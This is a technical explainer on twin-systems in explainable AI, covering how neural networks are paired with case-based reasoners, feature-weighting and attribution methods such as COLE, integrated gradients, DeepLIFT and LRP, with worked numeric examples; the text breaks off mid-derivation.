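# Twin-systems: explaining a neural network with the nearest cases of a matched case-based reasoner

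## What a twin-system is and where the idea came from

A twin-system pairs a trained neural network with a case-based reasoner that uses the same data. The network makes predictions, and the reasoner explains each one by finding past examples similar to the input. Twin-systems are a method in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. The method's appeal is that it leaves the network unchanged. Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny of University College Dublin coined the name in 2019, though other researchers had by then been building such pairs for twenty years.

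### A house price and two past sales

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, called features, and passes them through layers of units. The features of a house might be its location, floor area and number of rooms. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs for known examples are close to the recorded answers. A late internal layer, called the latent layer, represents the input as a vector of numbers, which the remaining layers use to produce the answer. A network that predicts a quantity, such as a price, outputs one number. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

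Anyone with access to the network can read its weights, but they do little to explain its predictions. Because the network uses non-linear functions, an extra ten square metres may raise the predicted price of one house a lot and barely change that of another, and no single weight shows either effect.

The k-nearest neighbours rule (k-NN) is easy to follow. It stores the training examples, finds the k closest to a new input, and predicts by a vote or an average of their labels. Case-based reasoning (CBR), a broader tradition of solving new problems by finding similar old ones, usually relies on k-NN. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) describe the full CBR cycle in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*: retrieve a past case (a stored example with its outcome), reuse its solution, revise the solution if it doesn't fit, and retain the result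 as a new case. Most twin-systems stop after retrieval.

House prices are the standard illustration of a twin-system, and *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) uses them to introduce the idea. A neural network predicts the price of a house accurately but without an explanation. Its twin, a k-NN system, stores the past sales used to train the network. The designer extracts from the network a measure of how much each feature matters, uses these measures as weights in the k-NN search, and shows the user the nearest sales. The explanation is that the house should sell for this price because houses similar in the features that matter sold for similar prices.

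The weights matter because they decide which sales come out nearest. In an invented example with every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, the network values a house with location 0.8 and floor area 0.5 at €400,000. Sale A has the same floor area but a location of 0.4, and went for €280,000. Sale B has the same location but a floor area of 0.95, and went for €410,000. Plain k-NN picks A, since a gap of 0.4 is smaller than a gap of 0.45, so the user sees a €280,000 sale offered in support of a €400,000 valuation. If location counts three times as much as floor area in the network's pricing, applying that weight raises A's gap to 1.2 and leaves B's at 0.45. B is then the nearest neighbour, and its price is close to the network's valuation.

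Nugent and Cunningham (2005) argued in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* that when rules or decision trees are used to approximate a complicated model, they become harder to read the more faithfully they copy it. They cited a 1998 result by Domingos, whose readable substitute for an ensemble (several models combined) kept only 60% of the accuracy gained by combining the models. A retrieved case stays equally simple however complicated the model is, and it describes something that really happened. But Nugent and Cunningham conceded that a novice may not see why the case is relevant to theirs, because the similarity measure can contain a lot of domain knowledge that the novice lacks.

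Keane and Kenny attach similar conditions to the house example, each of which can fail independently. The network must be reasonably accurate, the extracted weights must reflect what it computes, the neighbours must not relate to the query in too complex a way, and the user needs enough expertise to compare the two.

### The five conditions

Keane and Kenny needed a definition strict enough to sort a large and messy literature, and they settled on five conditions.

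1. Two techniques: the system combines a neural network with a CBR technique, typically k-NN, because the job demands both accuracy and interpretability.
2. Separate modules: the two run side by side as independent parts.
3. Common dataset: both work on the same data.
4. Feature-weight mapping: some description of what the network has learned, typically its feature weights, goes into the retrieval step of the reasoner.
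5. Division of labour: the network delivers the predictions, and the reasoner explains them.

The reasoner gets its weights from the network, so the two are "independent" only in the sense that the network does not depend on the reasoner. Removing the reasoner leaves every prediction unchanged, so adding one does not reduce the network's accuracy.

The conditions rule out many similar-looking systems. In the most common kind, a network extracts features or weights, and a k-NN predictor uses them to do better than it would on the raw data. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) describes an older relative of this design, a 1997 medical system in which the network generated hypotheses that guided the search for cases. Both are pipelines in which the reasoner makes the final prediction, so there is no separate network prediction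 for it to explain, and the division of labour that a twin-system requires is missing.

A pair in which both parts make predictions is not a twin-system either. Several systems for forecasting sea temperature, oil spills and red tides alternate between a network and a case-based reasoner, and monitor both sets of predictions to maintain accuracy. They keep the two techniques in separate modules, but no weights pass from one to the other, and the reasoner is not meant to explain anything.

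*MBNR* (Park, Im and colleagues, 2004) is a harder case to classify, from the same tradition as the first twins. It uses a neural network to give the reasoner a new set of weights for each case. Keane and Kenny exclude it, despite its close resemblance to feature-weight mapping, because the network was trained to produce weights rather than predictions. The method therefore can't be used to explain an existing network that predicts prices.

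Other designs put the cases inside the network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained a network that classifies a handwritten digit by its distance, in a latent space, from learned prototypes of each digit. The comparison with prototypes is part of the prediction, so the modules are not separate. Keane and Kenny left open whether deep k-nearest neighbours, which matches a network's internal layers to stored cases, is a twin-system.

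### Twenty years of scattered work

Using this definition, Keane and Kenny searched Google Scholar between January and March 2019, four times by keyword and once by following citations to eight key papers. They checked 1,102 results by title and abstract, kept 379 for a closer look and read 90 in full. Of those 90, 34 described true twin-systems, but they covered only 21 distinct systems because groups often published the same one more than once. Most of the rest described pipelines, used different data for the two parts, or had little to do with explanation. The search was probably fairly complete for its purpose, since the same papers kept turning up under different keywords, but it relied on a single search engine and on Keane and Kenny's interpretation of their own definition.

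Researchers first coupled neural networks with case-based reasoning in 1989. In 1999, two groups independently developed the first pairs that meet all five conditions.

One group was at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, where Chung-Kwan Shin, Sang Chan Park and their colleagues began with data on semiconductor yields and went on to standard benchmark datasets. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2000) sum up the approach in *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning*. They calculated feature weights from the trained network, used them to link the two methods, and presented the most similar stored examples as the explanation of the prediction. The group saw early that there are many ways to extract such weights and that these would have to be compared, and they tried four.

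The other proposal came from the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) used the trained model itself to measure similarity. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia. For a new patient, they took the activations of the hidden layer (the values of its units) and looked for the past patients with the closest activations. In principle the same method works for a decision tree. The researchers saw medicine as the natural application but, according to Keane and Kenny, published no detailed results and no trial with users. It is still the paper that later reviews of explainable AI cite for case-based explanation, usually without mentioning the more thorough Korean work.

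In the mid-2000s a group in Dublin took up the problem again, without citing the Korean researchers. Nugent and Cunningham made many slightly altered copies of the query, recorded the network's prediction for each, and fitted a simple linear model to those predictions. They then used the model's coefficients as weights in the search for cases. They also had a different idea of which case to show. The group's later paper, *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009), reports that showing the nearest neighbour has shortcomings. A case that lies between the query and the decision boundary, the line where the prediction would flip, can be more convincing. To convince someone that they are over the drink-drive limit, one might point to a similar person who drank a little less and was still over it. The Dublin researchers also ran some of the few user tests in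 this early literature.

Deep learning then brought the idea back, mostly among people who didn't know about the earlier work. The 2019 survey aimed in part to fill that gap in their knowledge. The same year, Kenny and Keane compared the older weighting methods with newer ones, including their own, COLE, which searches for similar cases by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They also extended twins from tabular data to convolutional networks that classify images. An image has no ready-made features such as floor area, so the search for similar cases runs on the latent layer.

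### The wider definition of 2021

Two years later, the Dublin researchers had built methods that their definition did not cover, so Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) revised it in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*. They replaced "feature-weight mapping" with "functionality mapping". Under the new definition, the network may pass the reasoner feature weights, some other measure of feature importance, or only its predictions, and the reasoner may use these to adapt retrieved cases as well as to retrieve them. It may also explain with three types of example instead of one.

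They illustrate these with a farmer whose network forecasts 23 tons of grass next week. A factual explanation answers "why?" with a similar past week, such as one two years earlier that had the same sort of weather and fertiliser use and yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual explanation answers "why not more?" with a change that would alter the forecast, such as doubling the fertiliser to reach 28 tons. A semi-factual explanation describes a change that would make no difference, such as doubling the fertiliser and still getting 23 tons. The last two examples could not both hold for one farm in one week. The farmer can act on the counterfactual, and the semi-factual may stop them from over-fertilising.

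The wider wording covers quite different methods from the same group. One, for tables of data, needs nothing from the network except its predictions. It searches the stored data for pairs of cases that have different outcomes and differ in at most two features, finds the pair nearest the query, and applies the difference between them to the query. Another, for images, finds features of the query that would be unusual in the alternative class, changes them to typical values, and uses a generative model to draw the resulting picture.

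This is a real loosening, and I-beam clarity about what counts as a twin suffers a little for it.

The explanations that Nugent and Cunningham defended were persuasive because they were real events. An image from a generative model is not a real event, and neither is a hypothetical farm week with double the fertiliser. Keane and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that a method which sees only the network's predictions is "getting by" on minimal information and will always be approximate.

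### Justifying an answer and showing how the network reached it

"Explanation" can mean two different things, and the claims people make for twins depend on which one they mean. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues, drawing on a 2005 framework that two of them helped write, define transparency as a system's ability to explain how it reached an answer, and justification as its ability to explain why the answer is good. For the €400,000 house, transparency would mean following the computation from location and floor area through the layers to the price. Justification would mean giving reasons to think €400,000 is about right. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues often prefer justification, because a bare trace of the reasoning may not satisfy the user and can even do harm.

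Kenny and Keane place twins "much closer to justification than transparency", and the survey classes them as post-hoc explanation by example, meaning evidence supplied after the fact. That seems right, because the network set its price without using the similar sales, which the retriever found afterwards. Kenny and Keane are not always so careful, however. Later in the same paper they write that twins potentially provide transparency as well, and a short overview, *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), describes the reasoner as in one sense a proxy for the network. That is a stronger claim than calling it a source of supporting evidence, because a proxy has to behave as the network does.

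Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, would deny that a twin's cases either explain or justify the network's prediction. He argues that showing similar cases is sound only when the model itself works by k-NN or something like it, because for any other model it implies a way of deciding that the model doesn't use. He also argues that the cases don't justify anything, and gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The reply is true of banks, but it doesn't give Sutton's motive or show that robbing them was a good idea.

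Dodge seems to me too strict about justification in a case like house prices, where recent sales of comparable houses are ordinary evidence of value.

His objection about soundness is stronger. The feature-weight mapping is meant to answer it by making the retriever treat cases as similar when the network does, and how well it does so has to be measured.

Even a faithful mapping doesn't correct the network's mistakes. Kenny and Keane show a network that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin retrieves three training images labelled 0 that look rather like a 6. Most people can read digits, so they can see that the network is wrong and understand why. Someone who doesn't know the local market couldn't use their own knowledge to spot a wrong price shown beside three comparable sales.

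## Weighting the features: one set of weights or one per case

The two house sales showed that feature weights can change which case a twin-system presents. Plain k-NN weights every feature equally. Phetkaew, reviewing the Korean group's *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory-Based Learning to Data Mining* under the same title, calls equal weighting k-NN's most important assumption and says it is false for most data-mining problems.

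Without weights, the features a network ignores distort the distance between cases more as their number grows. Suppose a network's output depends on only one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and the dataset has twenty others. If a stored case differs from the query by 0.3 on each of those twenty, they add 20 × 0.3² = 1.8 to its squared distance, while the feature that matters can add at most 1. The nearest neighbours will therefore mostly be cases that happen to match the query on features the network ignores.

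### The weighted distance

Weights correct for this by making some gaps count for more than others. For a query q and a stored case x, the distance is

d(q, x) = √( Σᵢ |wᵢ| · (xᵢ − qᵢ)² )

where xᵢ and qᵢ are the two values of feature i, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum runs over all the features. Some weighting methods produce negative numbers, so the formula takes the absolute value: a distance depends on how strongly a feature affects the output, and the direction of the effect is irrelevant. For a feature with categories instead of numbers, Phetkaew gives the usual convention, a gap of 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't. The designer also has to put the features on a common scale beforehand, or floor area in square metres will swamp a location score between 0 and 1.

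In this formula the weight multiplies the squared gap. The house example in the previous section multiplied the gap by three, which equals a weight of nine here. With a weight of three, sale A lies at √(3 × 0.4²), about 0.69, and sale B stays at 0.45, so B is still nearest. But the two conventions can pick different nearest cases. If A's location gap were 0.25 and B's floor-area gap 0.5, multiplying the squared gap by three would make A nearest (0.43 against 0.5), while multiplying the gap by three would make B nearest (0.75 against 0.5). A designer who takes weights from one paper and a distance formula from another may therefore show the user different cases than the first paper's method would.

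### Reading one set of weights off the network

Global methods produce a single set of weights for the whole dataset. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* compares three of them.

Sensitivity, which the Korean group used, measures what happens when a feature disappears. For each training case, set feature i to zero, run the network again and record how far the output moves. The weight is the average movement:

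Sᵢ = (1/N) Σ |P⁰ − Pⁱ|

Here P⁰ is the original prediction, Pⁱ is the prediction with feature i at zero, and the sum covers all N training cases. Phetkaew's slides divide each change by P⁰ before averaging, so a €40,000 change on a €400,000 house counts the same as a €20,000 change on a €200,000 house. Without the division, expensive houses dominate the average.

The method's weak point is that it sets features to zero, which can be an unrealistic value. A house with no floor area resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's output for it may be close to arbitrary. Rescaling each feature so that its average is zero helps, because removing a feature then means replacing it with its average value.

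Perturbation makes a smaller change. It shifts the feature up and down by a set amount σ and records both changes in the output:

Wᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ δ(Lⱼ, i, σ)

Lⱼ is training case j, and δ is the total size of the two changes. Kenny and Keane set σ at 20%, following earlier work that found roughly that range best. They believed nobody had yet tried the method in a twin-system. A 20% shift suits floor area but works poorly for a yes/no feature, because it turns a 1 into 0.8, a value no real case has.

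Connection weights, a method that Olden and Jackson proposed in 2002, doesn't run the network at all. It follows every path from an input feature i through a hidden neuron k to an output j, multiplies the two weights on the path, and adds up the products over the H hidden neurons:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ · Wₖⱼ

If one path has weights 2 and 3 and another has weights 4 and −1, the feature scores 6 − 4 = 2. Garson's older algorithm uses absolute values, so it doesn't account for the second path partly cancelling the first.

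That is an improvement only if both paths are active together, and in a non-linear network they may not be. The networks in Kenny and Keane's first experiment used hidden units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Take a network with one feature x, two such units that receive x and −x, and a last layer that adds their outputs. The network computes the absolute value of x. The connection weight of x is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so the model's only feature appears to have no importance, even though the two paths never cancel because one of them is always off. The method also had no version for networks with several class outputs, so Kenny and Keane could apply it to only four of their seven datasets.

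Sensitivity and perturbation both tracked the network more closely than unweighted k-NN did, on average, in their tests.

### The Korean comparisons

In 2000 the Korean group compared sensitivity with three other measures, called activity, saliency and relevance. In the form Phetkaew gives for a network with one hidden layer, all three use the same paths as the connection-weights measure but square the weights before multiplying them. They differ in one factor, which scales the paths through each hidden unit.

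| Measure | Further factor for each hidden unit |
|---|---|
| Saliency | None |
| Activity | Variance of the unit's activation across the training data |
| Relevance | Variance of the weights coming into the unit |

The activity factor gives little weight to paths through a hidden unit whose value barely changes from one case to the next, because such a unit can't account for differences between the cases' predictions. Squaring now gives the feature x above a positive score, but it also counts two paths as evidence of importance even when they really do offset each other.

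The group tested the measures on two artificial problems and on real data about breast cancer, credit, sonar signals and car fuel consumption. Sensitivity and activity seemed to do best, and the researchers argued that these two were more faithful to the function the network computes. But Keane and Kenny note that the conclusions changed from dataset to dataset, so both measures are good candidates but neither is best in general. From 2014 Biswas and colleagues revisited sensitivity, then converted the trained network into an AND/OR graph (a diagram of which combinations of conditions lead to which output) and took the weights from that. The graph method beat other methods in several new domains.

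A weighted search also coped better with irrelevant features. According to Phetkaew, the system's error rate stayed low as the researchers added them, while the share of queries it declined to answer rose moderately. The system declined a query whenever the network and the reasoner gave different classes, so some of the stability in the error rate may come from dropping the hard queries. For numerical predictions, the system declined if the two answers were too far apart and otherwise reported their average, so the reasoner was changing the answer as well as explaining it.

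### Where a single set of weights fails

All of these methods assume that a feature matters equally everywhere in the data. A small example shows what goes wrong when it doesn't.

Suppose a network has two numerical inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a switch. Its output is x₁ when the switch is on and x₂ when it is off. The switch is on in half of the training cases, and x₁ and x₂ have the same range. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero changes the output in half of the cases, so sensitivity gives them equal weights.

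For the query (5, 1) with the switch on, the network's output is 5. Two stored cases also have the switch on: case a is (5, 9), with output 5, and case b is (4, 1), with output 4. With equal weights of 1, b is at distance 1 and a at distance 8, so the twin shows b. But a is the better explanation, because it has the same output as the query for the same reason, and its difference on x₂ doesn't affect anything the network computes here. With weights (1, 0), a is at distance 0 and b at distance 1, so the twin shows a.

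No global weights can do this for every query. The pair (1, 0) would ignore x₂, which is all that matters when the switch is off, so the retriever needs weights that depend on the query.

The Korean group reached the same conclusion early. In *A local weighting method to the integration of neural network* (2001), Park, Shin and colleagues replaced their earlier constant weights with a separate set for each query and tried the method on one of their artificial problems. The fuller version was MBNR, the 2004 system that the previous section excluded from the definition of a twin. Keane and Kenny report that the local weights did markedly better than global ones, whose results changed little with the number of neighbours.

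But MBNR trains its own network to produce the weights, so it can't explain an existing one. Its good results are evidence that local weights help k-NN to predict, but they don't show whether local weights extracted from a trained network describe that network better.

### Fitting a line around the query

Nugent and Cunningham's local method works on an existing network. It fits a linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the query. They altered one feature at a time, adding a controlled amount of random noise to a number or swapping one category for another. They then used the absolute value of each coefficient as that feature's weight in the search for cases.

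Their running example was a network that predicts blood alcohol from a person's weight, gender, last meal, units drunk and time spent drinking. Blood alcohol rises after drinking and then falls, so a straight line fitted to points on both sides of the peak would give the wrong slope for someone whose level is falling. To avoid this, they weighted each copy by its closeness to the query, which brings the line near the tangent to the curve at that point.

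The advantage of local weights is clearest when a person has drunk nothing. Body weight and gender then have no effect on blood alcohol, though they matter for anyone who has been drinking. In the local model for a 73 kg man who had drunk no units, the amount drunk was the only important feature, and the search returned a 69 kg man who had also drunk nothing.

Two of their other examples are harder to reconcile. In one, the query was a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units, the retrieved case weighed 70 kg, and the system treated the 9 kg difference as insignificant. In the other, the query was an 85 kg man who had drunk 4.9 units, the retrieved case weighed 80 kg, and the system treated the 5 kg difference as the reason for the retrieved case's higher blood alcohol. Physiology suggests the opposite, since body weight should matter more when there is more alcohol to dilute. The network may have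 learned something odd about heavier drinkers, or the linear fit may have been rough, but a user couldn't tell which from the explanation. Nugent and Cunningham judged all of their sample explanations convincing, but the samples are the only evidence they offer that the method works.

The procedure resembles LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME also alters the query, collects the model's predictions and fits a simple local model to them. It presents that model's coefficients as the explanation, whereas Nugent and Cunningham used theirs mainly to choose a case, and added a short text on which features mattered. Keane and Kenny point out that LIME's creators did not cite Nugent and Cunningham's work.

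Because of this resemblance, Kenny and Keane tested the 2005 method with LIME's code, which alters features at random, and found it no better on average than global weights. The switch example suggests why the difference in procedure could matter. Changing one feature at a time gives copies that a linear model fits exactly, with coefficients of 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 4 for the switch, because flipping the switch moves the output from 5 to 1. If the copies vary all three features at once, and half of them have the switch off, the output follows x₁ in one half and x₂ in the other. When all the copies count equally, the fitted coefficients for x₁ and x₂ are each about a half, the same as the global weights. Giving nearby copies more weight reduces this mixing by an amount that depends on how the code measures nearness. The disappointing result may therefore be due to the implementation as much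 as to the idea.

Even exact local weights can give misleading distances, because they describe the network around the query and the search applies them to cases that may be far away. Suppose a temperature replaces the switch, so that the output is x₁ above 20 degrees and x₂ below. For a query at 30 degrees, small changes in temperature never cross the threshold, so temperature gets a weight of zero. A stored case with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 2 and a temperature of 10 is then at distance 0 from the query (5, 1), tied with case a, although its output is 2 and comes from x₂. To separate these two cases, the retriever needs information about how the network treated each stored case as well as the query, which Kenny and Keane's COLE adds.

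## Retrieving cases by feature contributions

COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations) describes each stored or new case by how much each feature contributed to the network's output for that case, then searches for stored cases with contributions similar to those of the new case.

The simplest estimate of a feature's contribution is its value times the slope of the output with respect to that feature. In the temperature example, the query has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1 at 30 degrees and the output is x₁, so the contributions of x₁, x₂ and temperature are (5, 0, 0). Case a, which is also warm, has the same contributions, so its distance from the query is 0. The cold case, with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2 at 10 degrees, has contributions (0, 2, 0) because its output comes from x₂. Its distance from the query is √29, or about 5.4, so it is no longer tied with case a.

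### Contributions in a linear model

In a linear model with weights wᵢ and bias b, the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

and the contribution of feature i is cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. The contributions and the bias add up to the output exactly. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* rests the case for COLE on this property. A list of feature values describes the case but leaves out what mattered to the model, and a list of weights is the same for every case. The contributions combine the two, so they come closest to the sum that decides the output.

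For a linear model with one output, running k-NN on contributions is the same as multiplying each feature gap by the size of its weight, as in the house example, with one set of weights for the whole dataset. The two are the same because the gap between two cases' contributions on feature i is wᵢxᵢ − wᵢqᵢ, which is wᵢ times the gap in the feature itself. COLE differs from global weighting only when the slopes vary across the data, or when cases belong to different classes and so use different weights.

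### Estimating contributions in a deeper network

A network with hidden layers has no single list of weights to multiply by. Kenny and Keane expected the effective weights to change at every point of the input space, so they estimated the contributions directly, without computing weights. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes COLE as a way to extract feature weights, which is slightly imprecise for this reason. To estimate the contributions, Kenny and Keane tried three attribution methods, a kind of method that researchers had developed mainly to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier.

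A network with one feature shows how the three differ. Its output equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, which two hidden units can produce as max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0. Value times slope therefore gives a contribution of 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without the feature.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, deals with this by looking at more than one point. The user chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and draws a straight line from it to the actual input. The method averages the slope of the output in feature i along that line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

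cᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output under study, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between baseline and input. A program approximates the integral by computing slopes at a series of points, so each case needs as many passes through the network as there are points.

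DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), also compares the input with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on both and records the change in each unit's activation from the baseline to the input. It then works back from the output, replacing the slope of each non-linear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, this ratio is 2/2 = 1 for the first hidden unit and 1/2 for the second, so the network's overall multiplier is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before. DeepLIFT's contributions also add up to the change in output. However, DeepLIFT can give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function but are built differently, which cannot happen with integrated gradients.

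Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, has no explicit baseline. It passes the output score backwards and, at each unit, divides it among the inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's sum. These shares can become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, so the version that Kenny and Keane used, epsilon-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominator. In networks whose units pass positive sums and block negative ones, each feature's contribution is almost exactly its value times its slope, provided the biases also receive shares of the score. LRP therefore gives the feature in the example a contribution of 0 and assigns the missing 1 to the bias of the second hidden unit.

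The baseline needs more thought than it usually gets. Kenny and Keane used a reference of zero for DeepLIFT and a black reference point for integrated gradients, a term from image work that presumably also means zero for every feature. As with sensitivity, the meaning of zero in tabular data depends on the scaling. Zero represents the average house if the designer has centred the features, and the smallest house if floor area runs from 0 to 1. A feature that equals its baseline value contributes nothing, however large its effect on the price. In a linear model with one output, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the distances between cases, because changing it shifts each feature's contribution by the same amount in every case.

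### The algorithm

COLE runs in five steps.

1. Train the network in the usual way and leave it unchanged.
2. For each training case, run the network and pick the output neuron to explain. A two-class network may have a single sigmoid output, which squashes the score into a number between 0 and 1, and then there is only one neuron to pick. A softmax network turns one score per class into probabilities, and there COLE picks the neuron of the class that the network predicts for that case.
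3. Attribute that neuron's output to the n features, and store the n contributions.
4. Do the same for the query.
5. Run ordinary k-NN, without weights, on the stored vectors, and show the user the original cases that belong to the nearest ones.

The attribution function in the 2019 paper returns contributions for every class, but the algorithm keeps only those for the predicted class. An efficient program would compute only those.

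Step 2 uses the class the network predicts, even if the recorded label differs. If the network misclassifies a handwritten 6 in the training set as a 0, COLE stores the image's feature contributions to class 0, which will tend to place it near the real zeros. A user who asks why the network classified another image as a 0 might then see a picture labelled 6. This accurately reflects what the network does, but it is a confusing explanation. Kenny and Keane avoided the problem in their main tests by removing misclassified training cases.

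Matching on contributions can also pair cases that look very different. In the network that computes the absolute value of its one feature, all three attribution methods, with a baseline of zero, give both x = 2 and x = −2 a contribution of 2. COLE therefore captures the feature's importance, which connection weights could not, but it treats the two cases as identical because the network gives them the same output. If the feature were a temperature, the user would see a day at −2 degrees as the explanation for a day at +2. Whether this helps depends on whether the user knows, or can guess, that the sign doesn't matter.

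COLE builds one store of vectors for all queries, while LIME fits a new linear model for each query. Keane and colleagues count this as an advantage. They argue that because case-based reasoning is not linear, a single reasoner can approximate a whole non-linear network more accurately than LIME's linear models can.

### Images and the latent layer

Pixels make poor features for this kind of search. Shifting a handwritten digit a little to the left changes most of its pixels, so pixel contributions would place two images far apart even when a person sees them as the same. Kenny and Keane instead applied COLE at the latent layer.

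A convolutional network turns an image into a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth. Each slice along the depth is a map of where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The network then reduces the block to a vector x of n activations, either by averaging each map or with a fully connected layer, in which every unit takes every number in the block as input. The remaining layers compute the class scores from x. COLE treats the n activations like the features of tabular data and attributes the predicted class's score to them.

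The networks that Kenny and Keane trained themselves had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The latent vector came from the first fully connected layer and held 128 activations in most tests and 1,000 in the others. Because two more layers followed, Kenny and Keane used DeepLIFT to estimate the contributions. In another test, they used InceptionResNetV2, a ready-made network of 572 layers, as a fixed feature extractor and trained a small network on its features. The twin in that test explains only the small network.

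The same limit applies, less obviously, to every latent-layer twin. The contributions describe how the last layers used the activations, but not how the earlier layers produced those activations from the pixels. Two images can have the same contribution vector even if a person cannot see what they have in common.

When only one linear layer follows the latent vector, no attribution method is necessary. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, write such a network as

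f(I) = xW + b

where I is the image, x its latent vector, W a matrix with one column of weights per class, and b the biases. The contribution of activation i to class c is simply xᵢWᵢc. The 2019 paper already gives this shortcut: multiply each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. Its own networks had too many layers after the latent vector for the shortcut to apply, so the paper describes it without testing it.

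In 2021, *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues) named the shortcut COLE-HP and presented it as new. According to Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, COLE-HP finds neighbours with the Hadamard (element-by-element) product of a convolutional network's activations and its classification weights. HP presumably stands for Hadamard product, and the calculation is the same as in the 2019 paper. Ford and Keane add that the search takes its candidates only from the predicted class. The 2019 algorithm instead searches all the training cases and relies on the contributions to rank cases from the right class highest.

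Anyone who uses COLE through a software library should check which version it contains. Xplique's *COLE*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, defines the search space as A(x) ⊙ x, where A(x) is an attribution map and ⊙ is the Hadamard product. By default, A(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes. With a single linear layer after x, the slopes are the weights to the predicted class, so the default matches COLE-HP. With more layers, the default is value times slope, which missed the contribution in the capped network above. If the user chooses integrated gradients instead, the documented formula multiplies by the feature's value a second time, and the results no longer add up to the output.

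The documentation also credits the original paper with showing that the product with the gradient was best, but the 2019 text contains no such test. It compared three attribution methods, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, and DeepLIFT did slightly better than the others. The paper also places the search at the vector x, while the documentation describes a split at the last convolutional layer. A distance computed over that layer's whole output would compare images position by position, so two photographs of the same dog could end up far apart if the dog is in the left half of one and the right half of the other.

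### A worked example with two classes

Suppose the latent layer has two activations and feeds a single linear layer with no bias. The weights to class A are (4, 0.1) and the weights to class B are (0, 1). The query's activations are (1, 3), and the store holds two training cases, t1 and t2.

| | Activations | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted class | Contributions to predicted class | Activation distance from query | Contribution distance from query |
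|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 3) | 4.3 | 3 | A | (4, 0.3) | | |
| t1 | (0.6, 3) | 2.7 | 3 | B | (0, 3) | 0.40 | 4.83 |
| t2 | (1.1, 1.5) | 4.55 | 1.5 | A | (4.4, 0.15) | 1.50 | 0.43 |

A search on activations, of the kind Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999, retrieves t1, so the user would see a case of class B as the explanation for a prediction of class A. The search on contributions retrieves t2. The network puts both t2 and the query in class A mainly because of their first activations.

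The reversal comes from the weights. t1 differs from the query by only 0.4 on the first activation, but each unit there is worth 4 points to class A. The difference therefore lowers A's score by 1.6 points, more than the query's 1.3-point lead over B. t2 differs by 1.5 on the second activation, which lowers A's score by only 0.15.

According to Keane and colleagues, neighbours found by contributions are cases that the network puts in the same class as the query, and the features that mattered are similar. The shared class is a tendency, since the search can also return cases from other classes. The tendency is strong partly because each vector describes contributions to the case's own predicted class. If all three cases had been described by their contributions to A, t1 would have been 1.6 away from the query instead of 4.83, though t2 would still have been nearer.

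The example also shows that the baseline can affect which case is retrieved once there is more than one class. The table uses a baseline of (0, 0). Suppose the designer instead chooses the average training case, which happens to be (1, 3), the same as the query. The query's contributions become (0, 0). t1 differs from the baseline only on the first activation, which has no weight for class B, so its contributions to B are also (0, 0). t2's become (0.4, −0.15). COLE would now retrieve t1, at distance 0, and show the user a case from the wrong class.

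This happens because a case near the baseline has contributions close to zero for every class. An average baseline therefore causes this problem for the most typical queries, and a zero baseline causes it for cases with little activation anywhere. Kenny and Keane report only one setting for each attribution method, so their results don't show how often the baseline changes the retrieved case in real data.

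### Why the retrieved case has a similar score

For a single output neuron, closeness in contributions limits how far apart two outputs can be. Write c(x) for the vector of contributions of case x. The bias is the same for both cases, so it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other:

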